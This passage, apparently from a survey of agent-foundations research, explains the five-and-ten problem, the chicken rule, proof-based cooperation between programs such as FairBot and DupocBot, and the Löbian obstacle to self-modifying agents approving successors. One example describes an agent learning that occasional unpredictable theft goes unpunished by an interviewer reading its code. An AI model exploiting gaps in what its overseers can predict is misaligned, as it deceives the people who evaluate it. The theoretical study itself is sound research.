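Suppose the possible utilities are 0, 1, 5 and 10, and the agent tests 10 first for both notes. It records 10 for the ten immediately, but records 10 for the five only if the theory refutes taking the five. In that case the notes tie. If the agent breaks ties in favour of the five, it would take an action that the theory had refuted, which soundness rules out. If it breaks ties in favour of the ten, it takes the ten. If the theory does not refute taking the five, the agent records 5 for it and still takes the ten.

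The theorem covers any finite number of actions. One action *dominates* another if its real utility and its first-tested utility are both higher than the other's first-tested utility. Leaving ties aside, exactly one action dominates every action with a higher real utility and is not dominated by any action with a lower real utility. The agent takes that action. In the first example, the five dominates the ten because the five's real utility of 5 and first-tested utility of 1 are both higher than the ten's first-tested utility of 0.

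The only search orders that guarantee the best action in every world are therefore those that start, for each action, with a utility at least as high as any the world could yield. This amounts to playing chicken, because the agent would record the highest possible utility for any action the theory refuted. Starting lower is risky. Suppose the agent first tests 3 for one action and 8 for a second action that really yields 4. If the theory refuted the first action, the agent would record 3 for it and at least 4 for the second. By Löb's theorem, the theory does refute the first action, and the agent won't take it even if it would yield a million.

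That argument allows the rejected action to be worth much more, so it applies when utilities have no upper limit. When only a few utilities are possible, an agent can sometimes start from the second-highest utility for one action and still always choose well.

The setting is also narrow in that the agent makes a single choice in a world whose code it knows, the payoff depends only on the action, and the theory proves every genuine theorem about payoffs. There, the agent could avoid the problem by working out what *any* program that took the ten would get. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges this, but wanted to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by proof, which requires them to reason about their own output. A later result does not assume a fixed search order. It covers any agent that consults an oracle about the consequences of its actions and would halt on any consistent set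 of answers. If such an agent does as well as possible in every simple world, it must play chicken with its actions one after another.

### A version in provability logic

In provability logic, the agent does not need a separate chicken rule. The designer ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst. Starting with the best outcome, the agent checks each action in turn and takes the first one that the theory proves leads to that outcome. If there is no such action, it moves on to the next-best outcome. If it finds no such action for any outcome, it takes a default action.

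When the agent is offered the two notes, it first checks whether taking the five leads to getting 10. The theory could prove this only by proving that the agent doesn't take the five, but then the agent would take the five and the theory would be wrong. So if the theory is sound, the answer is "no". The agent then checks whether taking the ten leads to getting 10. The answer is "yes", so it takes the ten.

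The search order still implements the chicken rule. If the agent proved that it won't take an action, it could also prove that the action leads to the best outcome, so it would take that action on the first pass.

This version also makes the agents easier to study. Researchers can describe the agent and its world by formulas in which every condition for the agent's action has the form "it is provable that ...". Provability logic guarantees that such a set of formulas has a solution, and an ordinary program can calculate it. So researchers don't need an oracle to find out what an agent with one would do.

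### What the rule costs

Benson-Tilsen finds the chicken rule unappealing because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. The agent can no longer prove what it will do before it acts, though it can still prove what each action would lead to. Nesov argued in a comment on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* that this is not much of a handicap, since the decision is supposed to depend on comparing those outcomes and so should remain unknown until the comparison is finished.

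A more practical worry is that the chicken rule needs a sound theory. Suppose somebody tells a greenhouse program with this rule that it never floods the floor. The program can now prove that it will not flood the floor, so the rule makes it flood the floor. The premise would have been true if the program had not had the rule. An agent that gets its premises from thermometers and advisers will have some false ones, so it is dangerous to give it a rule that turns a false prediction directly into an action. The designer would at least have to keep premises about the agent's own behaviour out of the theory.

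Benson-Tilsen also leaves open whether an agent would delete the rule if it could edit its own code. The agent might find some reason to delete it, but it cannot prove that the rule never applies and so wastes time. An inconsistent theory would refute every action and so trigger the rule. A proof that the rule never applies would therefore prove that the theory is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

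*Two issues with playing chicken with the universe* calls the rule a "hack" that blocks one contradiction without defining what a counterfactual is. Its example is an agent that always pictures the number it is about to choose. Brain scans make it possible to prove that the agent pictures 5. Choosing 10 would mean picturing 10, so supposing that it chooses 10 leads to a contradiction, from which anything follows. This apparently requires no proof that the agent won't choose 10, but such a proof is only a step or two away. If choosing 10 contradicts what the theory proves, the theory refutes choosing 10, and an agent with an oracle would apply the rule. The example could at most get past a check that limits proof length, but the objection that the rule doesn't define a counterfactual still holds.

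*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives better support for that complaint. In this world, action 2 yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if the agent's theory, a standard theory of arithmetic, is consistent, and 0 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 if the theory proves that this yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Since the theory is consistent, action 1 seems to be worth 10. Yet the theory proves that it yields 0:

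1. Suppose the agent takes action 1 and does not get 0. Then it gets 10, and the theory is consistent.
2. The agent takes action 1 only if the theory proves that action 1 yields 10.
3. In that case the theory also proves that the agent takes action 1, and therefore that the agent gets 10. So it proves that it is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, the theory is then inconsistent, which contradicts step 1.

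So the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Step 2 is valid, but it reasons backwards from the action to its cause. Causal models prevent this by cutting the links between an action and its causes, and the post concludes that logic has no good equivalent yet. The example also counts against a popular suggestion to tell genuine counterfactuals from spurious ones by trusting the conditional with the shorter proof. If the agent's search is limited, the theory can eventually prove that action 1 yields 10 by running the agent and finding that it takes action 2, but this proof is much longer than the proof that action 1 yields 0.

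The chicken rule has a similar weakness. A *model* of a theory is a mathematical structure in which all its theorems are true. A consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency, so it has "nonstandard" models in which the sentence "this theory proves a contradiction" is true, although no such proof exists. When an agent with the chicken rule has a genuine theorem for each action, the actions it rejects occur only in these nonstandard models, where "the theory refutes this action" is true and the rule therefore makes the agent take it.

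This does no harm with banknotes, which are worth the same in every model. But suppose action 2 yields 5, and action 1 yields 0 if the theory refutes it and 10 otherwise. The agent takes action 1 only in models where the theory "refutes" it, so the agent proves that action 1 yields 0 and takes action 2. No refutation actually exists, so action 1 would have yielded 10.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

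Demski and Garrabrant argue that the problem often remains when an agent reasons with probabilities instead of proofs, if it is only a little uncertain. Real agents are uncertain about nearly everything, including their own hardware, but an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still reason its way to taking the five in the case where it does face it.

If the agent is certain of its decision, every other action has probability zero, and the 0/0 problem returns. The obvious counterpart of the chicken rule is to take any action that has probability zero. Benson-Tilsen warns that in Paul Christiano's framework for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, this rule may give the action only an infinitesimal probability.

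Another approach is to make the agent occasionally try each action at random and learn from the results. The agent must not be able to predict these trials, or it could treat them as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest having the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do, which is similar to the chicken rule.

Random trials show an agent what happens when it acts unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes the same action as a matter of policy. In one example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. An occasional random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer could not have predicted it or regards it as a freak event. The agent could then learn that stealing is worthwhile. But if it stole as a policy, the interviewer would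 see this in the code and not hire it.

A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested that the agent use randomness only in its reasoning, by supposing that a random program occasionally replaces it. Slepnev objected that this works only if all copies of the agent are replaced together. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent normally takes both boxes and the replacements are independent. If the participant takes one box, a random program has probably replaced the participant but not the predictor's copy. The opaque box is then probably empty, so taking one box looks bad.

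Benson-Tilsen suggested developing a theory of *logical uncertainty*, or how to reason without already knowing everything that follows from one's beliefs. An agent that has not worked out its decision could then give each action a sensible probability. Five years later, Demski and Garrabrant agreed that the problem is unavoidable for agents assumed to know all the logical consequences of their beliefs, but thought that agents without this knowledge might run into it too.

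They still listed the problem as open in 2019. Philosophers call a logically impossible supposition a *counterpossible*, and "the program takes the ten" is one if the program's code implies that it takes the five. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein) discusses one attempt that uses graphical models and another that uses proof search. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) defends functional decision theory, which is meant to do better than both causal and evidential decision theory when others can predict the agent. The paper acknowledges that fully stating the theory requires an account of logical counterfactuals.

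*On the Proof-Theoretic Structure of Counterfactual Inference* (Więckowski, 2025) defines systems of rules for drawing conclusions from counterfactual assumptions, and these rules take into account whether an assumption agrees with the facts. Standard logic makes no such distinction, which is why a refuted action implies everything. An agent would still need to know which facts to keep when it supposes that it takes the ten, and it is unclear whether it should keep its own source code as one of them. Newcomb's problem also remained in dispute in 2026, as Neal noted.

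### Should the action rule be a premise?

McCarthy put the Advice Taker's main action rule, premise 16, among the program's other premises, so that people could change its behaviour by telling it things. Nesov argued instead, in the comments on Slepnev's 2010 post, that the rules that determine which arguments lead to which actions should not belong to the theory that produces the arguments. If an agent can work out what it will decide, it can find spurious arguments for any decision. Adding the premise that the agent takes the better action makes the theory inconsistent, as it did in Newcomb's problem. One can still use that statement from outside the theory to check whether the agent is doing well.

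Premise 16 did not cause this problem in 1958. It yields orders such as do(walk), and none of McCarthy's premises links an order to a prediction that the program will carry it out. The Advice Taker also never rejects one plan for another, so a spurious proof that a plan works badly could not affect it.

Giving the program a premise about its own future behaviour would change this. Under McCarthy's premise 14, doing y is a way to bring about z if y is possible and "did(y) → z" holds. Suppose the arrow is the "if ... then" of standard logic and the program proves that it never does y. Then "did(y) → z" holds for every z, and doing y twice would count as a two-part plan for any goal. Premise 16 would then yield the order to do y, which amounts to a kind of accidental chicken rule.

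Nesov later tried to put the decision inside the theory after all. *Consequentialist formal systems* (Nesov, 2012) starts from the observation that spurious arguments come from refuting "the agent takes action 1". Nesov therefore introduced a new symbol, B, with no meaning of its own. The agent takes action 1 if the theory proves B, and action 2 if it proves "not B". The theory also contains "moral axioms", one for each sentence S and utility u:

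- If the provability of S implies that the utility is u, and the utility is at most u, then S.

Suppose action 1 gives a utility of 10 and action 2 gives 5. If B is provable, the utility is 10, the highest possible. B then follows from its axiom, so the agent finds a proof of B and takes action 1.

A reader showed that the axioms do not work. Let C be a contradiction, and suppose the theory proves that the utility is either 5 or 10:

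1. The utility is at most 10. So by the axiom for C, if "C is provable" implies that the utility is 10, then C.
2. C is false, so "if C is provable, then the utility is 10" must be false as well.
3. A conditional is false only if its first part is true and its second part false. So the utility is not 10.
4. The utility must then be 5, which means that it is at most 5. The same argument with 5 in place of 10 shows that it is not 5 either.

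The theory is therefore inconsistent and proves every sentence. Nesov had removed one conditional with a false first part, but "if C is provable, then the utility is 10" also has a false first part. The reader suggested replacing the axioms with one-way rules of inference, which would block the inference from "C is false" back to the conditional. Nesov preferred to keep the standard rules and did not know whether the axioms could be repaired.

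Even if the action rule is kept out of the premises, the theory can still describe the agent's source code, including the part that picks the action with the highest utility. Nesov allowed that an agent can know it maximises utility if it doesn't use this knowledge to work out what each action would lead to. This is compatible with much of what McCarthy wanted. A designer could store the action rule as a sentence that people can replace by telling the program a new one, as long as only the routine that carries out actions reads it and the theorem prover never uses it as a premise.

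## What happens when each agent acts on what it can prove about the other?

Löb's theorem can make an agent that reasons about its own code take the worse of two notes. When two agents reason about each other's code, the same theorem can make both of them better off. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with the row player's first:

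| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. If the players meet only once, game theorists therefore expect both to defect and get 1 each, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

Now suppose the players are programs, and each receives the other's source code before it chooses. A program called CliqueBot cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies therefore cooperate, and CliqueBot defects against any program that defects against it. Moshe Tennenholtz pointed out in 2004 that this is an equilibrium between the programs' designers, since neither designer could gain by submitting a different program. The equilibrium is fragile, because adding a comment to one copy makes both defect. If each program instead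 ran the other's code to see what it does, each would simulate the other simulating it, and neither would finish.

### Two FairBots

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. FairBot searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard theory of the whole numbers that can also describe programs and proofs. We assume for now that it finds a proof whenever one exists, however long.

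FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because it can prove from the program's code that the program will cooperate. It finds no such proof for a program that always defects, so FairBot defects.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, but this is harder to see. Each cooperates only if it proves that the other does, and neither has an instruction to go first, so it seems that both searches for a proof must fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two would do. All of them either gave the wrong answer at first, as Critch had, or gave an invalid argument for the right one.

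Both FairBots cooperate. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and let B be "the second cooperates with the first".

1. By the second FairBot's code, if A is provable, then B.
2. By the first FairBot's code, if B is provable, then A.
3. If "A and B" is provable, then A is provable and B is provable.
4. So if "A and B" is provable, then A and B.
5. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable.

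Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it needs. Vladimir Slepnev, who designed the proof-searching agent for Newcomb's problem, first proved this. The proof is finite because Löb's theorem relies on a sentence about its own provability, so the proof doesn't have to follow each program's search into the other's endlessly.

FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Otherwise it defects. Two FairBots would therefore both defect if neither found a proof, but Löb's theorem guarantees that the proof exists, so they both cooperate.

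### Why opponents cannot exploit FairBot

FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent cooperates. If its theory is sound, the opponent really does cooperate, so FairBot never gets 0.

FairBot can be exploited even if its theory is consistent. Suppose the theory is Peano arithmetic plus the false premise that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, this theory is consistent. Suppose also that the opponent cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that 0 = 1, and otherwise defects. The opponent always defects, but FairBot's theory proves that it cooperates, so FairBot cooperates and gets 0.

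FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would get 3 instead of 2 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. A program that always cooperates fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes, but to prove this, PrudentBot must prove that FairBot's search finds nothing, which requires the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot therefore uses a stronger theory for this proof than for the proof that its opponent will cooperate with it.

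### Limiting the search

A real program has to stop searching at some point. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the limited version DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DupocBot(k) checks every proof of up to k characters and cooperates if one shows that its opponent cooperates with it.

If k is 10, DupocBot defects even against a program that always cooperates, because no proof that the program cooperates fits into ten characters. A billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, would be more than enough.

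The circularity looks even harder to resolve with two DupocBots, because a proof that retraced the other program's whole search would seem to need more than k characters. When Critch and colleagues presented the puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and academics, around 95% guessed that neither program would find a proof and both would defect.

Barasz and colleagues had assumed that their results would carry over to limited proof searches. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch recalls never having seen a satisfactory proof of this claim, and suspecting that it might be hard to write up because it was false. Critch later proved the claim with a bounded form of Löb's theorem.

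Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy". Suppose the theory proves, for all k above some number, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Suppose also that f(k) grows faster than the logarithm of k. Then the theory proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

For two DupocBots, f(k) is k. If there is a proof of at most k characters that its copy cooperates, DupocBot(k) cooperates too, and the theory can prove this implication from the code. So both cooperate for every sufficiently large k.

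The theorem makes four assumptions about the proof system:

- It can express every function that a program can compute.
- It can write the number k in roughly log k characters, as ordinary decimal notation does.
- Its proofs can introduce abbreviations.
- If a sentence has a proof of n characters, the system can verify that proof in at most some constant times n characters.

The last assumption is needed because Löb's argument moves from "L is provable" to "'L is provable' is provable". This step always works when proofs can be any length, but under a length limit the second proof might be too long. The assumption about writing numbers explains why a large k helps. A single proof of fixed length covers every k above the threshold, and applying it to a particular k adds only about log k characters. Since k grows much faster than its logarithm, the resulting proof fits within the limit once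 k is large enough.

The theorem doesn't give a minimum value for k, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists finding an explicit threshold for a specific proof system as an open problem. The time needed to search proofs in alphabetical order also grows exponentially with their length. Critch and colleagues reply that the order doesn't affect the theorem. If both programs tried the known proof of cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second.

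Critch proved that two different programs with different search limits also cooperate, as long as both limits are large enough and each program cooperates whenever it finds a suitably short proof that the other cooperates.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

CupodBot(k) has the opposite default and cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects against it. Two CupodBots with a large k both defect, even though the program seems friendlier and, with a sound theory, never defects against an opponent that cooperates. A short proof that they defect would make them defect, so the bounded theorem applies to "CupodBot(k) defects against its copy" just as it did to cooperation. With k at 10, they would find no proof and would cooperate.

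Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they could not prove it. The two programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they must take opposite actions. But both use the same proof checker, and nothing guaranteed that it treated the two actions alike.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (November 2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues settled the question for a specific proof system that does treat them alike. They added two symbols to Peano arithmetic, one for each action, and a premise that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a valid proof then yields another valid proof of the same length. They also named programs so that the same swap turns DupocBot(k)'s name into CupodBot(k)'s.

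The outcome then follows in a few steps:

1. DupocBot(k) searches for a proof that CupodBot(k) cooperates, and CupodBot(k) searches for a proof that DupocBot(k) defects.
2. The swap turns either proof into the other, so both searches succeed or both fail.
3. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect, although DupocBot had proved that it cooperates. A sound theory rules this out.
4. So both searches fail, and each program takes its default action. DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

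With the payoffs above, DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets 0 for every k. DupocBot defects, but CupodBot cannot prove this within its limit. The match would need a separate argument in a proof system that treats the two actions differently.

Duclaux and colleagues also formalized the whole framework in Lean 4, a language in which a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every step of every proof. The code is about 159,000 lines long, and AI agents wrote most of it. Readers can rely on the kernel to check the proofs, but they still have to check that ten basic definitions mean what they should.

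More than half of the lines replace the assumption about verification with a proof. In this system, the number of symbols needed to verify a proof of n symbols is bounded by a degree-16 polynomial in n, rather than by a constant times n. This weaker bound is enough because Löb's argument only requires verifying proofs that are very short compared with k.

The framework determines the outcome of 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on whether one program can prove, within its limit, that another program's search fails. For example, one program searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot and cooperates if it finds none. Against DupocBot(k) the search fails, so it cooperates. But DupocBot(k) can cooperate only if some proof of at most k symbols shows that a search of the same size fails. Such a proof would show that the theory can prove, in about k symbols,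 that it contains no contradiction of about k symbols, and nobody knows whether it can.

### Why the circle helps here

Critch and colleagues described another program, DIMCID, which defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough search limit, DIMCID defects against every program, including one that always cooperates, with which Critch and colleagues had expected it to cooperate. If DIMCID proved the conditional, it would defect. "I cooperate" would then be false, which would make the conditional true whatever the opponent did. Because a proof of the conditional would make it true in this way, Löb's theorem implies that it can be proved, so DIMCID defects.

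This is the five-and-ten problem again. Against DupocBot, DIMCID gets 1, although it would have got 2 by simply cooperating.

DupocBot's reasoning is as circular as DIMCID's, and both are valid. But DupocBot acts on a theorem about what its opponent does, so cooperating is safe if its proof system is sound. DIMCID acts on a theorem about what would follow from an action it then doesn't take. Such a theorem can be true whatever the opponent would have done, so soundness doesn't protect DIMCID or the agent that takes the five.

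An agent can sometimes safely act on a conditional it has proved. Another of Critch and colleagues' programs, CIMCIC, cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Cooperating makes the first part true, so the opponent must cooperate as well. Two CIMCICs with large limits cooperate with each other, and no opponent can exploit a CIMCIC.

Löb's theorem can lead agents to defect as well as to cooperate, depending on which action the designer has set a proof to trigger. This is why two DupocBots cooperate and two CupodBots defect.

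No program can get a payoff of 3 by defecting against DupocBot, because DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. Critch imagines two such programs in separate rooms, printing their answers simultaneously. Cutting one program's output line and sending "defect" down it would not affect the other program, so causal decision theory seems to recommend defecting at the last moment to get 3. But a program that does this has different code, and its opponent would find no proof that it cooperates.

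### Readable code, shared theories and the choice of program

These proofs are useful only if each program receives the code its opponent actually runs. If the opponent shows one program and runs another, a proof about the first does not guarantee what the second will do. Even the real code can be too complicated to analyse. DupocBot defects if the shortest proof that its opponent will cooperate is longer than k characters, even when the opponent would have cooperated.

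The programs' theories must also overlap, but they don't have to agree on everything. Barasz and colleagues point out that a FairBot whose theory includes "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" still cooperates with one whose theory includes "Peano arithmetic is consistent". They cooperate because the five-step argument works within the part their theories share. But other opponents could exploit the FairBot with the false premise.

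Even with readable code and a shared theory, the designers might not submit programs that cooperate. Two DupocBots are in equilibrium, because no program can get more than 2 against either of them. But two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because they ignore their opponents' code, so neither designer can gain by being the only one to switch.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes five kinds of program that cooperate with their own kind in equilibrium. If designers choose their programs independently, different kinds also need to cooperate with each other. Some pairs do, such as DupocBot and CIMCIC when their proof-search limits are large enough.

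Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and unconditional defectors, in which programs that scored above average became more common. Every population they sampled ended in full cooperation under one assumed answer to the open question about proof lengths, and about 96% did under the opposite answer. Two designers who each submit one program for a single game can't rely on this selection, so they would have to agree on suitable programs beforehand or guess.

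## Can an agent trust conclusions that it, or a successor, will draw later?

Suppose a greenhouse program is meant to keep its plants alive until September. In June it cannot prove that opening the vent on a particular afternoon in August will be right, because that depends on future temperatures. It can only plan to keep measuring, look for proofs about the vent when the time comes, and act on the ones it finds. To prove in June that this plan will work, it must prove that acting on proofs it has not yet seen will not kill the plants.

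The older designs mostly avoided this problem. The Advice Taker orders one step and then deduces again, without checking whether its later deductions will be reliable. McCarthy and Hayes's reasoning program proves that a whole strategy works, but their example, walking until the sign reads "Chestnut Street", has no step in which the walker looks for a proof and acts on it.

The problem is harder to avoid when a program can replace itself. If somebody offers the greenhouse program a cleverer version of itself, the program needs a proof that installing the new version will turn out well, as it does for any other action. But the new version is useful because it will find proofs that the old one could not, so the old one cannot work out in advance everything the new one will do. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) named this problem *Vingean reflection*, after the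 science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents it as part of making sure that self-improving AI systems stay aligned with human interests.

### Approving a successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that take an action only if they can prove that it achieves their goal. The paper calls such an agent *tiling* if it will approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

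Let G be the sentence "the plants survive". The program running in June uses a theory T, and it takes an action only if T proves that the action leads to G. The program that may replace it in July has the same action rule but uses a theory T′. The June program can install the July program only if T proves that doing so leads to G. The natural proof goes like this:

1. By its code, the July program does b only if T′ proves "if the July program does b, then G".
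2. Suppose the July program does b. Then T′ proves that sentence.
3. Whatever T′ proves is true. So if the July program does b, then G.
4. The July program does b, so G.

We assume that the July program always does something. The June program can then get steps 1 and 2 by reading code, and step 4 is modus ponens. But step 3 relies on the truth of theorems that nobody has proved yet. The June program also needs step 3 for every possible b, since it does not know which action the July program will choose.

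Suppose the two programs use the same theory, so T′ = T. Step 3 then requires T to prove "if T proves S, then S", where S is "if the July program does b, then G". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it already proves S. So T would have to prove beforehand that the plants survive whatever the July program does, including sealing the vent in a heatwave. If T could prove that, the July program could act at random without proving anything.

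Normally the June program cannot prove this, so it must turn down the replacement, even if the July program is an exact copy that runs twice as fast. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the *Löbian obstacle*.

A designer cannot remove the obstacle by adding step 3 to T as a premise. T would then prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent, and the June program would approve any replacement.

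Löb's theorem helped the two DupocBots because a proof that they cooperate makes them cooperate, whereas a proof that sealing the vent saves the plants doesn't affect whether the plants survive.

### A successor with a safe default

Requiring a proof that the goal will be achieved is very strict. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) uses a milder rule. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing. A component called the suggester, which is clever but not fully trusted, can propose another action together with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof, takes the proposed action if the proof is valid, and otherwise takes the default. This is much like the Missouri program with a fallback.

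A designer can easily argue that such an agent does at least as well as its default, because the agent takes either the default or an action that T proves to be no worse, and what T proves is true. Fallenstein and Soares wanted the agent to be able to use the same argument to approve a successor of the same kind. The agent can show from facts about the world that the successor will take over, and that the successor's default is at least as good as its own. It must then show that the successor's choice will be at least as good as the successor's default.

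That last part again requires the successor's theorems to be true. If the agent and its successor both use T, Löb's theorem implies that T must already prove that *every* possible action is at least as good as the successor's default. The default would then have to be the worst thing the successor could do, which is the opposite of what a designer wants.

The milder rule therefore runs into the same obstacle. In this model, the obstacle also affects an agent that doesn't want to change. Leaving its own code alone is still an action that leads to a successor, one identical to the agent, and the agent needs the same argument to show that carrying on as it is will turn out well.

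### Putting it off forever

It might seem that a sensible agent should simply be allowed to rely on its own later reasoning, whatever Gödel proved. Fallenstein and Soares give an example of what can go wrong. An agent wants a certain button to be pressed but does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step. It reasons as follows:

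1. Suppose I wait.
2. At the next step, I will either press the button or find a proof that it will be pressed even if I wait again.
3. What I prove is true, so in both cases the button gets pressed.
4. So it is fine to wait.

The agent waits. At the next step it reasons the same way and waits again, so it never presses the button. This is the *procrastination paradox*. The argument depends only on the agent's reliance on its own future conclusions, not on any details of formal logic, so it could also affect agents that do not search for proofs. Paul Christiano and others designed a system that uses probabilities instead of proofs, partly to avoid the Löbian obstacle, and Fallenstein and Soares report that it allows almost the same procrastination.

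An agent that uses ordinary set theory presses the button by default, because it cannot prove that its later self will be right and so cannot prove that waiting is fine. For this reason, Fallenstein and Soares see the Löbian obstacle as how set theory avoids the paradox. A proposed solution must therefore let agents approve their successors but keep them from approving an endless series of successors that each leave the work to the next.

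### Relying on weaker theories

Löb's theorem does not prevent an agent from proving that a *weaker* theory is right. Let T0 be standard set theory. Let T1 be T0 plus the premises that whatever T0 proves is true, let T2 extend T1 in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T7 can take step 3 for a successor that uses T6, so it can approve that successor.

The successor can approve one that uses T5, and after seven replacements the agent uses T0 and can't approve another. If we apply the model to the greenhouse and count each day's program as the successor of the previous day's, and one Monday's program uses T7, then the following Monday's program uses T0 and can't approve a successor.

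A designer could start with T1000 instead, but would have to guess how many steps the agent will need. Another problem is that each successor, though meant to be an improvement, can prove less than its predecessor about which theories are consistent, and so about which successors are safe.

Fallenstein found a better sequence in 2013, made up of infinitely many sound theories, each of which proves that the next is right about sentences of a certain kind. Each theory can still prove something that the next cannot, but the sequence has no last member, so the agent never runs out of successors it can approve.

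These sentences state that something holds for every number, where a program can check any single case. If the world is computable, "the greenhouse does not burn down" has this form, because it means that the greenhouse is still standing at every hour. "Somebody eventually presses the button" does not have this form, because no single hour without a press shows that it is false. The agent therefore cannot trust its successors' conclusions about the kind of claim that led it to procrastinate.

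Fallenstein and Soares extended the method to agents that maximise utility, as long as the utilities are computable and later ones count for less. It is the best of their partial solutions, but they still regarded the problem as open. It works for an agent whose successors all use theories from a list the designer has prepared. It gives the agent no way to judge a successor that reasons differently.

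### Trust without proof

Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about its own proofs, but an agent can still think it very *likely* that its later conclusions will be right, just as mathematicians can be confident that arithmetic is consistent without being able to prove it in arithmetic. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and they look for tiling results about agents that maximise expected utility.

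Demski and colleagues say that an agent at one moment trusts an agent at another moment if the first would not prefer to modify the second, given the chance. An agent that follows causal decision theory fails this test in Newcomb's problem. It takes both boxes, but if it can rewrite itself before the predictor examines its code, it will turn itself into an agent that takes one box, because the rewrite causes the predictor to put the million dollars in the opaque box. Demski and colleagues consider a decision theory in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to another.

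In updateless decision theory, an agent does what it would have wanted to commit itself to before it made any observations. Suppose somebody who can predict the agent perfectly flips a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, but once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10. An agent that follows causal decision theory would refuse to pay on heads, so before the flip it would want to bind itself to pay. An updateless agent would pay anyway, so it has nothing to gain by binding itself.

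Demski and colleagues' simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole *policy*, meaning its response to every possible observation, in one calculation. Any policy that involves rewriting oneself has a counterpart that produces the same outward behaviour without the rewriting. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. The policy and its counterpart then have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because utility could otherwise depend directly on whether an agent changes its code.

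This gets around Löb's theorem but leaves the problem of the August afternoon largely unsolved. An agent would not need to rely on later reasoning if it worked out its response to every possible summer in advance, but no real agent can do that, as Demski and colleagues acknowledge.

An agent that chooses each response when it is needed, while uncertain what it will choose on other occasions, can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button on two occasions, and doesn't remember the first when it reaches the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, pressing red now is worth $5 and pressing green is worth nothing. It may therefore press red twice, and it would get $5 more if it were rewritten to press green both times.

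To exclude such cases, Demski and colleagues assume that whenever some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent also judges each of that policy's responses to be at least as good as its own. With this assumption, the agent again never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. They acknowledge that this theorem is weak, since the agent trusts itself only because they have assumed, without justification, that it believes its own decisions are good. They then try narrower assumptions, for example that a rewrite changes only one response.

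Even a satisfying theorem of this kind would show only that an agent sees nothing to gain by changing itself. An agent with badly mistaken beliefs about vents could meet that condition and still make bad decisions later. A human deciding whether to rely on an AI system needs to know more. *Abram Demski*, a profile on the website of MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, describes his current work, which is closer to this question. It uses *logical inductors*, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical sentences before anybody has proved or refuted them. One inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and another represents the progress of AI, and the problem is to find out when the first should trust the second.

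### The Gödel machine

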